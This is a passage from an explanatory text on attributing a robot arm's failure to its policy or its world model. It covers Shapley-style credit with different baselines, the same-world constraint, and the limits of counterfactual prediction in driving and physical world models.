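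The choice of baseline affects the credits. In a small maze, a character has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. If the baseline is a policy that moves at random, most of the steps get similar credit, because every one had to be right. If the baseline can walk to the goal but can't use the key, the steps after the door get almost no credit. For a kitchen arm that always makes the same choice in the same state, every action would get zero credit if the baseline were the arm's own policy, so the team would need a different baseline, such as a human operator.

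Suppose the team runs both methods on the missed mug, with a skilled operator as the baseline. If the action at step 4 gets high credit for the loss and the dynamics at that step get none, a better action was probably available, which suggests the policy was at fault. If both get high credit, the policy's action would have worked in the world the model predicted, as you would expect if the policy had learned from the model's mistake. If only the dynamics get high credit, the operator would probably have done no better at that step.

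But the team couldn't combine the two sets of credits into a percentage of blame for each component. The dynamics credits add up to the gap between the recorded run and the world model's prediction, while the action credits add up to the gap between the recorded run and the operator's run. Both totals may include the same lost mug. The two analyses also don't measure how a particular action and a particular dynamics error interact. To measure that, the team would have to treat all the actions and dynamics as players in a single analysis, which makes 40 players for a 20-step run. Even then, the result would not show why the policy had learned a bad action, because the training runs aren't part of the analysis.

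*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) instead breaks down the policy's contribution to a failure by input type and task phase. It replaces one type of input, such as the camera image, during one phase, and uses Shapley values to compare combinations of these replacements. The policy runs in closed loop each time.

### Keeping the circumstances the same

Methods of this kind estimate what would have happened in one particular run if a single thing had been different. They have to keep everything else the same, including circumstances that the camera didn't record. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls this requirement the same-world constraint.

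Suppose the mug's handle was wet in the failed run. A hybrid rollout corrects step 3, and a world model with no information about the water predicts the rest. The grip may then hold only because the predicted handle is dry, but the correction at step 3 will look like the cause. Shah points out a similar problem with language-model agents, where rerunning one step also resamples every random step after it.

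Chance can make a perfect world model look faulty, as it can in a replay test. If a grip holds 60% of the time but slipped in the recorded run, replacing that step with a perfect model's prediction recovers 60 points on average.

Li and colleagues assume that chance acts independently at each step, and their method draws new random outcomes whenever a run leaves the recorded path. They argue that this assumption doesn't restrict the environments the method can handle, because any environment of the type they study can be described this way without changing its best policy. That may be enough for training, but not for explaining a single failure, because two descriptions can both match all the data and still imply different things about what would have happened in a particular run.

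*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses a simple example to prove that data may not determine what another action would have done under the same circumstances. Suppose each of two actions produces an outcome that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one action gives 0.9. Under one rule, the other action would also have given 0.9 in the same hidden circumstances. Under another rule, it would have given 0.1. Both rules produce the same data, because nobody observes both actions under the same circumstances. Neither a larger dataset of this kind nor a more accurate world model can determine which rule is right.

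*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem from simulated driving. A car approaches a junction, and a red car comes out of a side street. The researchers gave a world model the images from before the red car appeared and had it predict what the camera would have shown if the first car had accelerated. The predicted video was plausible but wrong for that drive, because it left out the red car, which would have emerged either way.

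The researchers tested two models, Vista and DrivingWorld, on 186 cases in CARLA, where they could replay the same scene with a different action. A score of 0 meant the predicted video resembled one without the event, and a score of 1 meant it reproduced the event. Overall scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the model and the similarity measure. The researchers then took the images recorded after the prediction began, adjusted them to the new viewpoint and had the same models fill in the gaps. This raised the scores to between 0.64 and 0.70. Nearly all of the gain came from the adjusted images, so the models' main problem was missing information. But the predictions covered only one second, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts. Reusing recorded images would help less with an arm that changes the mug's movement by touching it.

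*Counterfactual World Models* proposes a correction for physical systems. It starts with the observed outcome $s'$ of action $a$ and adds the difference that the world model predicts between $a$ and an alternative action $a'$:

$$\hat s'(a') = s' + \mu(s,a') - \mu(s,a),$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the model's prediction for action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the model predicted that a push would move the mug 10 cm, but the mug moved only 9 cm. If the model predicts 6 cm for a gentler push, the corrected estimate is 5 cm. In four simulated systems, this correction raised the share of the variation in true counterfactual outcomes that the models could explain from 38–46% to 86–96%.

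The correction works if the hidden disturbance shifts both outcomes by about the same amount. If the arm instead delivers only 90% of every push, the gentler push would really have moved the mug 5.4 cm. The correction can also fail when objects make or lose contact, which often decides whether a grasp succeeds.

It also requires the model to predict correctly how a different action changes the outcome, which a low reward error doesn't guarantee. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared the predicted and actual effects of the same action changes for several sizes of TD-MPC2, a system that plans with a learned world model. Versions with larger errors in these predicted effects earned lower returns, while their reward prediction errors remained small and nearly constant.
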